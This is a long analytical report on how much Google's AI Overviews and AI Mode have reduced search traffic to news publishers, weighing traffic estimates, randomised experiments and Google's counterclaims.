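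Semrush's estimates may miss part of the loss across all 44 sites. PPC Land calls them visibility estimates, and visibility depends on how prominently a site's pages appear in results. If a page keeps its place but readers click on it less often, such an estimate may not fall as far as actual visits.

XSquareSEO's periods are also long. The second begins in June 2024, when AI Overviews were a few weeks old and AI Mode did not exist, and it includes the busy autumn of 2024. A site whose traffic was 25% above its old level for the first year and 20% below it for the second would come out 2.5% ahead over the two years, despite ending the period with far fewer visits than it began with. Chartbeat found a similar pattern for American publishers as a group. The 5% rise is therefore compatible with a steep fall in 2025 and is weak evidence of how much traffic publishers were getting by the middle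 of 2026.

Seven publishers appear in both the Journal's corrected chart and the reported results of the 44-publisher study. Reuters and Business Insider lost visits in both, though the reports of the study give no exact percentage for either. The table shows the other five. All the figures come from Semrush, but they cover different periods.

| Site | Latest 12 months against the 12 before | June 2024 to May 2026 against the 24 months before |
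|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | +16% | −3% |
| BBC | +15% | +23% |
| The Wall Street Journal | −18% | −36% |
| Time | −27% | −41% |
| The Washington Post | −44% | −35% |

Whether the Guardian gained or lost Google traffic depends on the period measured, and the Journal's own loss is twice as large in one period as in another. The other three sites each consistently gained or consistently lost traffic, so the division between gaining and losing sites is more reliable than any exact percentage.

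Some of the lost visits went to sites that are not news publishers. Eugene Levin, the president of Semrush, said in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* that Reddit had gained more traffic than all the media companies in one report had lost combined, and he called this "a redistribution". But in October 2026 Reddit said its own search visits were shrinking, which makes that explanation less convincing for the most recent losses.

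### The typical publisher

The answer for a typical publisher depends heavily on size. Chartbeat gave Axios figures for three groups of sites over two years:

| Size of publisher | Average daily page views | Change in search referrals over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

A total for the whole industry mostly reflects the large sites, because they have most of the readers. There are far more small sites, though, so a publisher picked at random has probably lost about half of its search visits or more. The companies that threatened to leave Google in July 2026 are all large. Their size has given most of them some protection, but Ziff Davis lost more than twice the average for large publishers, measured over a two-year period that ended later than the one for the average, in September 2026.

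Growth in search traffic is unusual even among sites owned by large companies. Detailed, a website about search engine optimisation, checked 490 sites that belong to groups such as Hearst, Condé Nast and Vox Media, and found that only 18% had more search traffic in April 2025 than in April 2024. Studies of a few dozen famous sites can easily produce more favourable results, since few sites are comparable to ESPN or the BBC.

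Losses also vary by subject. The advertising marketplace Index Exchange found that 69% of the publishers it works with had fewer advertising slots to sell in 2025, with an average decline of 14%. In health and nutrition, the decline was 40% to 50%. The number of slots depends on page views from all sources, so these figures are only indirect evidence of changes in Google visits, but they match the gap between People and the rest of its owner's sites.

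Losses are hardest to estimate for local newspapers. The Local Media Consortium, an alliance of local publishers, says its members have lost 25% to 50% of their search visits, but Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) found no separate measurement for American local news. The institute argues that the subjects local papers usually cover have held up better in search than industry-wide figures suggest. But about two thirds of the newspaper executives it polled in August 2026 expected their search visits to fall by at least another 25% within a year, and none expected them to grow.

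## Are AI summaries the cause of the losses?

AI summaries are one cause of the losses, but probably not the only one. In randomised experiments, an AI Overview cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where it appeared. Most searches still have no overview, so this effect could explain only a third to a half of the one-third fall in Google visits that Chartbeat measured in 2025. Changes in Google's ranking and readers' move to chatbots probably account for some of the rest.

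AI Overviews mainly lower the click-through rate. Visits also fall when people search less or Google ranks a site lower, even without an AI summary, so publishers can't tell the cause from a fall in visits alone.

### The Pew study

The best-known evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew, an American research organisation, recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of all their searches produced an AI Overview.

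The participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after a page with an overview (26%) than after one without (16%).

Pew did not see the participants' screens. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues explain in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) that the researchers repeated every search on 10 and 11 April and noted whether Google displayed an overview then. Some searches were almost six weeks old by then, so Pew must have put some in the wrong group. Random errors of this kind make two groups look more alike than they are, so the real difference may have been larger.

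Pew probably missed some clicks too, because it counted one only if the next page a participant opened matched a link on the April version of the results. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used browsing records from American desktop computers and found that 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another website. That is about twice Pew's higher figure, although the two studies defined a visit differently. Pew's finding that people clicked about half as often when a summary appeared is therefore more useful than either percentage on its own.

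Even so, the study can't show that the overviews caused the difference, because Google does not add them to searches at random. Pew found them more often on searches that were long, began with a question word, or contained both a noun and a verb. Someone who types "how long to boil an egg" may find the answer in a snippet without clicking anything, while someone who types "bbc weather" wants a particular site and will almost certainly click. Google is more likely to add an overview to the egg search, which is less likely to lead to a click even without one.

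Chapekis and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical model that accounted for the length and form of each search and how often each participant usually clicked, and the difference remained. But searches of the same length and form can still have different purposes, and Google does not publish its criteria for showing an overview, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out. Outside researchers therefore cannot be sure they have corrected for all of them. The Pew researchers themselves say that their data do not support causal claims. Google called the set of searches skewed and unrepresentative, according to PPC Land.

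### What publishers told the British regulator

DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, Metro and the i Paper, told the Competition and Markets Authority that AI Overviews cut its click-through rate by as much as 89%. According to Campaign Asia's *‘The weather is changing’*, that figure is for desktop computers and starts from a rate of 25.2%, so an 89% fall would leave about 2.8%.

The 89% figure for DMG compares searches in which the reader sees an AI Overview with searches in which the reader doesn't. It doesn't measure a fall in DMG's total traffic or in the number of Google searches, though a caption in the Campaign Asia article describes it as the latter. DMG would lose 89% of its search visits only if every search that leads to its sites showed an overview and all of them did as badly as this worst case.

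DMG also had a reason to choose a striking figure, because it wanted the CMA's planned stricter rules on Google Search to cover more Google products. In its response to the plan, *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, DMG Media welcomed the inclusion of AI Overviews and AI Mode and asked the regulator to add the Gemini assistant and Google News.

Other British figures are lower. Press Gazette has reported average falls of 56.1% on desktop and 48.2% on mobile, apparently for MailOnline, one of DMG's own sites. The search software company Authoritas measured a loss of almost 50% per search for British publishers (Brooker, 2025, *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*). That research formed part of a legal complaint against Google. All these comparisons share the weakness of the Pew study, because the searches with an overview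 may be ones that would have brought fewer clicks anyway.

An example from the PPA, a British trade body for magazine and specialist publishers, partly avoids the problem by following a single search over time. The click-through rate for a lifestyle magazine's article on how to get rid of a certain insect fell from 5.1% to 0.6% over a year. This 88% fall is nearly as large as DMG's. The article stayed on the first page of results and Google displayed it about as often as before, but during that year Google began answering the question with an AI Overview that listed the steps.

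This example shows what can happen to a page whose useful content can be reduced to a list of steps. But the PPA chose it to support its case, and other parts of the results page may have changed over the year. An experiment can avoid both problems.

### Experiments that hide the summaries

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that can remove an AI Overview before the user sees it and move the other results up to fill the gap. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States and followed each for up to two weeks on their own desktop computers. The software randomly assigned 396 participants to see Google as usual, 374 to see it without AI Overviews, and 295 to be sent to AI Mode whenever they searched.

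Random assignment avoids the problem with the Pew study. The groups with and without overviews were alike on average and made similar searches. The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an overview to someone in the group that could not see them, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without a summary.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches between them, and Google produced an overview for about 42%. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements.

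| Type of search | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no AI Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

An AI Overview therefore reduced clicks by 38%. The small difference in the second row is within the range of chance, as expected, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. According to PPC Land, the reduction is 39.8% in the paper's June 2026 revision.

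The table also makes the objection to Pew's method much less important than it looked in 2025. Looking only at people using Google as usual, as Pew did, would have meant comparing 0.38 with 0.63 and finding 40% fewer clicks on searches with an overview. The experiment puts the true effect at 38%, so at least among these participants, nearly all of the gap came from the overview itself rather than from differences between the kinds of search. This may not hold exactly for Pew's searches, which date from ten months earlier, when Google was showing overviews less often.

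More than 80% of the overviews were at the very top of the page, where they cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews further down had no measurable effect. Google might place overviews lower on searches where people are determined to click anyway, so moving every overview down the page would not necessarily bring the visits back.

When an overview appeared at the top, the first ordinary result lost more clicks than any other, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. DMG's 89% drop starts from a similar rate, 25.2%, which suggests that DMG was describing searches where its link was at or near the top. In the experiment, a typical link in that position lost only about half its clicks.

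Overviews did not make up for the lost clicks by leading people to search more. Both groups made about the same number of searches, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer visits in total. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably either, though the researchers say they might have missed a small effect.

A second experiment, with 1,100 participants, also found that AI search features reduce clicks. Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published it in August 2026, and Lazuk (2026) summarises the results in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while sending people to AI Mode for every search lowered it by 18.8 points. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) estimates that an AI Overview reduced clicks by about 40% in both experiments.

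The AI Mode result is a warning about what could happen if Google made AI Mode the normal way to search, but it does not measure AI Mode's current effect on publishers. The experiment forced AI Mode on everyone in the group, whereas people who choose it may be asking questions that would have brought few clicks in ordinary search. Many participants disliked it, and the group's use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so many participants removed the extension or installed another to bypass it that the researchers treated their AI Mode results as exploratory.

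Both experiments measured people who had agreed to take part in research. Agarwal and Sen also excluded anyone who did not use Chrome and Google regularly, and they collected no data from phones, where an overview can fill the whole screen. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people who get used to AI summaries eventually stop clicking even on searches without one. The 40% figure is the best available estimate for a search with an overview, but the effect on phones could be larger or smaller.

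### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines the effect on a real website, Wikipedia, which an experiment on a thousand people can't show. It uses the gap between launch dates in different countries. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not make them standard in Germany or France until at least 2025. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe.

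The study covered about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French. It counted the visits each version received from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. If an article on volcanoes lost search visits equally in English and German, the cause was probably something that affected both, such as the season. If the English version lost more after May 2024, AI Overviews are a likely reason.

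Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% compared with the German ones and by 4.82% compared with the French. The researchers estimate that this decline amounts to about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. They found no such gap opening in the months before the launch.

The method assumes that traffic to the editions would otherwise have moved together, and the researchers tested how far this could be wrong without undermining the result. The loss remains statistically clear as long as other causes pushed English and German traffic apart by no more than 40% of the largest gap that had opened before the launch. For French, the limit is 35%. These limits leave some room for doubt. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, though it had to stop in July 2024 because Google then launched overviews in Japan. All three comparisons show a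 fall, but its size is uncertain.

The experiment found a fall of nearly 40%, far more than even 5%, but it measured only searches with an overview. The Wikipedia study averages over all search visits, including those from countries without overviews and from other search engines. The effect would be about 5% if, for example, 40% of the readers were in the United States, a third of their searches had an overview, and each overview cut clicks by 40%.

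Some sites may gain from being cited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan contrast their results with research on Reddit, where comments increased in communities that AI Overviews could link to. AI Overviews often cited Reddit even for searches where it did not rank near the top of the ordinary results, so these links could bring it readers it would not otherwise have had. But that research measured comments rather than visits, and it ended well before Reddit reported its losses in October 2026.

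### How much of the decline could AI Overviews explain?

A publisher's total loss is roughly the share of its searches that show an AI Overview multiplied by the fall in clicks when one appears.

Suppose Google sent the gardening magazine 100,000 visits a month before AI Overviews. Google now shows an overview on the searches that brought 40% of those visits, and clicks to the magazine from those searches fall by 40%, from 40,000 to 24,000. The other 60,000 visits continue, so the magazine is left with 84,000, a loss of 16% (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16).

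If the magazine's records show that visits fell by 33%, to 67,000, then AI Overviews would account for 16,000 of the 33,000 lost visits, or about half, and the other 17,000 would have other causes.

The estimated loss is smaller when measured against the previous year, because overviews had already reduced visits by then. If overviews appeared on 15% of the magazine's searches a year ago, it had already lost 6% of its visits and was down to 94,000. The fall from 94,000 to 84,000 is about 11%, which would account for a third of a 33% decline.

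The invented numbers are close to the measured ones. Liu cites Similarweb's July 2026 estimate that 43% of American searches had an AI Overview, up from 15% a year earlier. These are averages for all searches, and the share varies by publisher. If overviews appeared on 90% of the magazine's searches, because nearly all its readers ask practical questions, it would lose 36%. A newspaper that gets most of its visits from breaking news might have an overview on only 10% of its searches and lose 4%.

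Digiday reports that many members of the PPA had click-through rates 10% to 25% lower than a year earlier, even where their rankings were stable. That range fits the calculation well, since comparing stable rankings leaves out most of the losses from a lower position in the results. The PPA's figures date from the summer of 2025, when overviews were less common than now, so the effect per search may have been larger for its members than in the experiments.

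The calculation leaves out AI Mode, which Google has made much easier to reach since May 2026. It also treats all searches as equally valuable before the overview arrived. For both reasons, the real loss from AI summaries could be larger than calculated, particularly in late 2026, but no study has measured it yet.

### Changes to Google's ranking and to Discover

A site that Google moves from second place to twelfth loses most of its visits from that search. Google changes its ranking several times a year, and some of the changes came soon after AI Overviews launched. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) notes that Google released a major ranking update in August 2024, three months after AI Overviews launched in the United States, and that both could have reduced news publishers' search visits. A chart of one publisher's traffic in 2024 can't show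 how much of a decline each caused.

Ranking explains differences between sites well. When one site moves down, another moves up, which helps explain how one publisher could gain 30% while another lost half. Ranking explains a fall across thousands of publishers less well, unless Google moved them all down in favour of other results, such as Reddit or videos. Google has probably done some of that. But ranking can't explain why the insect article lost its readers while staying on the first page, or why people in the experiments clicked less when the same results had an overview above them.

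The largest individual losses, however, are too big for AI Overviews alone to explain. If an overview cuts clicks by 40%, a site would lose at most 40% of its search visits, even if Google put an overview on every search. The aggregator AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* lists a 97% decline for the technology site Digital Trends. Even DMG's worst case, applied to every search, would not produce a decline that large. A lower ranking or a change in the site itself must have played a part.

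Chartbeat counts visits from Google Discover separately, so changes to that feed can't explain the one-third fall in visits from search. But Google has made publishers' articles less prominent in Discover too. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google had already pushed them down the feed in favour of posts from X and YouTube. In June 2026 it began replacing some article links with short AI-written texts, each about several related stories. Nicola Agius, who is responsible for search and Discover at the British newspaper group Reach, found one that grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez appearing at an Ariana Grande concert. Only the main story, from People, had a link she could open. The stories took different angles, and she said she would have read more than one.

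AI summaries in Discover may reduce publishers' traffic as AI Overviews did in search, but they were still rare in June 2026. The Discover losses in 2025 came before these summaries and must have had other causes, including the preference for content from X and YouTube.

### Readers who search less

Some readers now ask a chatbot instead of searching Google. Shi and colleagues followed 45,386 American households between October 2024 and July 2025. After a household began using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks later, they were about 39% below their earlier average. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, so ChatGPT sent few of these readers to publishers.

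Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so something else in their lives, such as a new job, might have changed their searches too. Shi and colleagues therefore also looked at 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account gained a better substitute for Google on a date they had not chosen. They used ChatGPT more afterwards, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall. Only households that had previously searched relatively little cut back, by about 36%.

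Chatbots were probably a minor cause of the losses in 2025, because too few people used them in place of search. ChatGPT's monthly reach in the study peaked at about 8% of households, compared with 49% for Google. Even if all those ChatGPT users had been average Google users and had cut their searches by 39%, total searches would have fallen by only about 6%. These figures are now old and cover only desktop computers. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google. Some of those are questions nobody would have put to a search engine, but chatbots could now be causing publishers much larger losses than in 2025.

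The evidence on social media and video is less direct. People who look for restaurants on TikTok or repair instructions on YouTube may search Google less, and Google would then show publishers' links less often. That could have happened alongside the fall in click-through rates, but it can't have caused that fall. Publishers can check this in the statistics Google gives website owners. If Google shows a publisher's pages as often as before, in the same positions, and fewer people click, readers have not left Google for another app.

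A weaker news cycle would also reduce searches, and the end of the 2024 election campaign may explain part of the American decline. But a general loss of interest in the news should have reduced publishers' total page views about as much as their visits from Google, and the total fell far less. Health sites also seem to have been among the hardest hit, though a quiet year in politics would not stop people from looking up symptoms.

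Zhao and Berman found that after May 2024, news sites got fewer visits both from search engines and from people who went to the sites directly. The drop in direct visits is one sign that publishers have a problem beyond search, because an AI Overview can't divert a reader who types in a newspaper's address. AI Overviews might still reduce direct visits over a longer period, since some regular readers first found the newspaper through Google, and fewer new ones now arrive that way.

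## What does Google answer, and does it hold up?

Google says that it sends websites about as many clicks as it used to, that those clicks are worth more, and that people like the new kind of search. The first claim may well be accurate, but Google has not published the numbers behind it, and publishers could have suffered the losses they report even if total clicks held steady. The claim that clicks are worth more is weaker, because the one experiment that tested it found no difference in quality.

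### Google's case

Google gave its fullest answer on 6 August 2025, when Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total unpaid clicks from Google Search to websites had been "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She added that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks", which she defined as clicks after which the reader doesn't quickly go back to the results.

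Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing visits. Someone who asks when the next full moon is may read the answer and leave, she wrote, as people did when Google began showing sports scores. But she argued that AI Overviews lead people to ask more and longer questions, and that the results page shows more links than before. In her account, readers are moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand writing, so sites that offer those gain traffic while others lose it.

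In a later interview covered by PPC Land, Reid explained why the number of searches might grow. People leave many questions unasked because finding an answer looks too difficult or too slow. If AI makes asking easier, they will ask some of those questions, and some of the new searches will lead to clicks that would not have happened otherwise. This is Google's best argument because, if it is right, AI summaries create new visits as well as replacing old ones.

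Other Google executives have repeated parts of the case:

- On 1 July 2025, John Mueller, who advises website owners on Google's behalf, said that clicks from pages with AI Overviews were of higher quality, according to PPC Land.
- On 4 December 2025, Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, told a Reuters conference that outbound clicks were "largely stable", as Republic World (2025) reported.
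- In April 2026, Reid told a Bloomberg podcast that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves (Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*).
- On 17 July 2026, Nick Fox wrote that Google was sending "billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features in Search alone". Search Engine Journal noted that he presented the older claim of billions of clicks a day as something Google had said before, but not the weekly figure.
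- In November 2026, Reid said in another interview that people "don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". She also gave examples of websites that AI can easily replace and others that it can't, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*.

Google appears to have made no new claim about publishers' traffic in October 2026, the month Reddit blamed AI summaries for its losses. Google changed how links look in AI summaries on 15 October. On 2 November, it had nothing to announce about giving publishers more data on AI search (Southern (2026), in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*), but it released some a month later.

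Before AI summaries, Google said it had sent more traffic to the open web every year since its founding. It now describes total traffic as "relatively stable", a weaker claim that would be consistent with a small decline.

### How clicks can stay level while publishers lose them

Google's total and the publishers' losses can both be true. In the invented example below, people search more, each search produces fewer clicks, and readers move from news sites to forums and video.

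| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Clicks per 100 searches | 60 | 48 |
| Clicks to news sites | 200 | 140 |
| Clicks to forums and video sites | 100 | 160 |
| Clicks to all other sites | 300 | 300 |
| Total clicks | 600 | 600 |

Google could truthfully call total clicks stable even if a news publisher's visits from Google had fallen by 30% and clicks per search had fallen by a fifth. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* argued when Reid's post appeared that if people search more than ever and clicks are only stable, the click-through rate must be falling.

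Total clicks can hold steady only if searches have grown enough to make up for the lost clicks. Similarweb estimated that the share of American searches with an AI Overview rose from 15% to 43% in the year to July 2026. If each overview cuts clicks by 40%, as the randomised experiments suggest, clicks per search would have fallen by about 12%, and searches would have had to grow by about 14% to keep total clicks level. This estimate is rough because it treats all searches alike and leaves out AI Mode, but a product that keeps adding users and features could grow that much.

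AI Overviews may not have caused that growth, since participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment searched as often without them. The two-week experiment may have been too short to reveal the new habits Reid describes, but its result does not support Google's argument.

Google's comparison also starts late. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that AI Overviews had already been running in the United States for more than a year when Reid compared August 2025 with the year before. Any clicks publishers lost in the feature's first months were already missing from both figures she compared. She had criticised outside studies for including losses from before Google launched its AI features, so the choice of dates weakens the evidence on both sides.

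The best figures on individual publishers from that period are more consistent with traffic shifting between sites than with a general collapse. In Digital Content Next's survey, publishers' Google referrals fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in May and June 2025. EMARKETER's *Google AI Overviews decrease referral traffic as much as 25%* adds that declines outnumbered increases by two to one, so a good number of members were gaining. Digiday cited the survey as evidence that Reid's post was wrong. But news and magazine publishers could typically lose 10% while traffic to the web as a whole stayed stable.

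Google's argument that clicks have shifted between sites has become harder to sustain since then. News sites tracked by Chartbeat lost about a third of their search visits in the year to November 2025, and even Reddit, a forum, has reported a decline. If Google's total is still stable, other sites must be getting many more clicks, but Google has not named them. Fox's remark that the web is thriving adds little support, since shops, forums and video channels can thrive while newspapers shrink.

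### Billions of clicks a week

Fox's "billions" of clicks a week may amount to only a few per user. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, so three billion clicks a week would be a little over one per user. Google has not given a more precise figure than "billions".

Google also hasn't said how the weekly figure compares with the total clicks it sends from search. Three billion clicks a week from AI features would be about 9% of all clicks if Google sends five billion a day, and about 21% if it sends two billion. These totals are hypothetical, but both are consistent with what Google has said.

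Links in AI summaries matter for some sites. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a site that withdrew from Google's AI features and used the change in its traffic to estimate that they had been sending about a fifth of its clicks. The site may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings after it withdrew, which would make its net loss smaller than 21%.

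Because of that possible gain, Fox's figure can't settle the dispute. It includes the clicks that AI features send but not the clicks they prevent. Suppose an AI Overview sends the gardening magazine 50 readers, while 200 readers who would have opened its ordinary link stop at the summary. Google can count 50 clicks from an AI feature, even though the magazine has 150 fewer visits.

### Are the remaining clicks better?

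Google's claim about quality is easier to test. If AI Overviews mainly remove visits from people who want one quick fact, hiding the overviews should bring those visits back and lower the average quality of visits.

Agarwal and Sen added this test to their paper in June 2026. For searches where Google had tried to show an overview, they compared the visits of people who could see it with those of people who couldn't. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that about 18% of visits in both groups ended within ten seconds without any interaction. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page in both groups, and time spent on the site did not differ measurably.

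The gap between the groups is so large that this result is hard to reconcile with Reid's explanation. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) quotes revised figures in which 100 searches led to 37 clicks with an overview and 62 without one. If 18% of visits were very short in each case, the numbers are as follows.

| Per 100 searches | Overview visible | Overview hidden | Lost to the overview |
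|---|---|---|---|
| Visits under ten seconds | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Longer visits | 30 | 51 | 21 |
| All visits | 37 | 62 | 25 |

If all 25 lost visits had been quick, about half the visits in the group without overviews would have ended within ten seconds. The researchers found that fewer than one in five did. They conclude that their data do not fit the idea that overviews mostly remove visits from people who barely look at the page.

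The experiment could not reliably detect a small difference in quality, so one could still exist. Google's claim also covers phones and all of search, while the experiment was narrower. But Google has the records needed to show a difference and has not released them.

Average quality can also rise without helping a publisher. If a site gets 100 visits, 60 of them good by Google's definition, and then loses 20 of the short ones, the share of good visits rises from 60% to 75%. The site has gained no readers and has lost whatever those 20 visits earned, because an advertisement at the top of a page can count as seen before the reader leaves.

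Reid is partly right that the losses fall on particular kinds of search. Agarwal and Sen found them concentrated in informational searches, where people want to learn something. They found no measurable change when people wanted a particular site or meant to buy something. Google tried to show overviews on 53% of informational searches, compared with 15% of searches for a particular site. That helps explain why a shop might notice little change while a health publisher loses many visits. Those visits still have value, because most publishers' work is informing people.

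### Do people want the summaries?

Reid wrote in August 2025 that people were happier with search and were using it more than ever. Google's evidence is mostly usage, which is real. But AI Overviews appear without the reader asking for them, so the number of people who use them is largely the number who searched on Google. Use of AI Mode is better evidence because people usually have to choose it.

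When Agarwal and Sen asked participants about their searches at the end of the two weeks, those who had seen no overviews said they were as satisfied and found information as easily as those who had. In *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, they conclude that AI Overviews can replace visits to outside sites without a measurable improvement for users.

This result is weaker evidence than the click counts. People may not notice that a search took ten seconds instead of forty, or remember it two weeks later. The participants were also regular Google users who had managed without the summaries until 2024. The result shows that people hardly missed the summaries, but not that they disliked them.

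In September 2026, publishers used this research to respond to Google. Digital Content Next's 17 September newsletter discussed research challenging Google's claims about AI Overviews, according to a Newsroom America listing that does not name the study. Four days later, *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) described a study of more than 1,000 users which found that AI Mode sends websites fewer clicks and that people dislike it. The description matches Stephanie Wang and her colleagues' experiment. That experiment forced some participants to use AI Mode for every search, so their reaction may not be typical of people who choose it.

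Google does not appear to have published a detailed reply to either experiment. Courtney Radsch, who directs a media centre at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly campaign group, expects Google to dispute them, as it did the Pew study in 2025.

### Google's criticism of outside studies

Reid said in 2025 that reports of dramatic losses often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or declines from before Google's AI features. That criticism applies to some of the best-known figures. The Wall Street Journal corrected its Semrush figures within a day, DMG Media's 89% figure describes a worst case, and several publishers had lost much of their search traffic before May 2024.

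Reid's criticism does not apply to the stronger evidence. Chartbeat counted visits and found a steep fall in 2025, after AI Overviews had launched, and the experiments did not yet exist when Reid wrote her post. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* also observed that the post left out who was winning and losing. Google asked readers to trust its own figures over other people's but did not publish them.

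Some outside data is more favourable to Google. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click-through rate of unpaid results on searches with an AI Overview fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% that December, then recovered to 2.4% in February 2026 (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026)). Readers may have become more willing to click past a summary. Google may also have begun showing overviews on searches where people were already more likely to click, which would raise the average without any change in behaviour. According to the same article, two editions of Seer's chart gave very different rates for July 2025, 0.57% and 1.8%, so the recovery is only an encouraging sign for publishers.

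### More links and Preferred Sources

Google has also changed its product in ways it says will help publishers. *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 3 June that Google had put more links inside the text of its AI answers and added previews of the linked websites. On 15 October, Google again changed the links and the cards that display them. In *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, Schwartz (2026) called this the "umpteenth" such update and thought Google's efforts to get people to click were still failing.

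Better links in AI overviews would have to draw more than ten times as many clicks to replace the lost visits. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the overview produced about 7% of the clicks on searches that had one, or about 26 of 370 clicks per 1,000 searches. Without overviews, those searches would have produced 620 clicks. To make up the difference, clicks on the overview's links would have to rise from 26 to about 276. The experiment took place in January and February 2026, before the changes described here, and no comparable study has measured their effect. The changes have probably increased clicks on these links, but a tenfold increase would have shown up in publishers' traffic by now.

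Preferred Sources lets readers pick the news outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories, the row of headlines Google shows for news searches. On 27 May 2026 Google extended it to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where it labels links to the outlets a reader has chosen. PPC Land reports that Google said the click-through rate doubled for labelled links. By 1 December Google had combined Preferred Sources with another feature under the name Google Favorites, according to a headline on Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*.

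Doubling the click rate can still bring in few extra readers. Suppose Google shows links to a newspaper 10,000 times in AI summaries and people click 1% of the time, which makes 100 visits. If 500 of those links are shown to people who chose the paper as a favourite, and they now click 2% of the time, the total rises to 105. The doubling may also exaggerate the label's effect, because people who pick a newspaper as a favourite were probably more likely to click on it already.

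Preferred Sources therefore helps most where a publisher already has loyal readers. The Guardian or a popular local paper can ask its subscribers to select it. A site that people find only when they need to remove a stain has no loyal readers to ask, and small sites of that kind have lost the largest share of their search visits.

### The click data Google released in December

For two and a half years after AI Overviews launched in the United States, website owners could not see how many clicks the summaries sent them. In June 2026 Google added AI reports to Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes reports that showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date, but did not include clicks.

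Google added clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console on 1 December 2026. Southern reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026) that Google would later add groups of related searches and a figure for a site's share of AI appearances. The release covered publishers worldwide and came before a British regulatory deadline, according to Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026).

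Google said at the same time that half of the sites that appear in its AI search features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Early checks by outsiders were less favourable. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026), an adviser to publishers, found a lower rate in AI features for most of the sites he examined, although he cautions that they are not a fair sample. Between the two periods he compared, every site appeared more often in AI search features, while click-through rates fell on most. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) described a check of ten sites in which the combined rate from AI features was less than half that of web search.

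Another comparison, published on 7 December, was more favourable to Google. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reports that AI links had a lower click-through rate than ordinary results across whole sites, but a higher rate on the same pages, for every type of page except homepages.

| | Ordinary results | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 4,000 clicks from 10,000 appearances (40%) | 100 clicks from 1,000 appearances (10%) |
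| Articles | 1,800 clicks from 90,000 appearances (2%) | 1,470 clicks from 49,000 appearances (3%) |
| Whole site | 5,800 clicks from 100,000 appearances (5.8%) | 1,570 clicks from 50,000 appearances (3.1%) |

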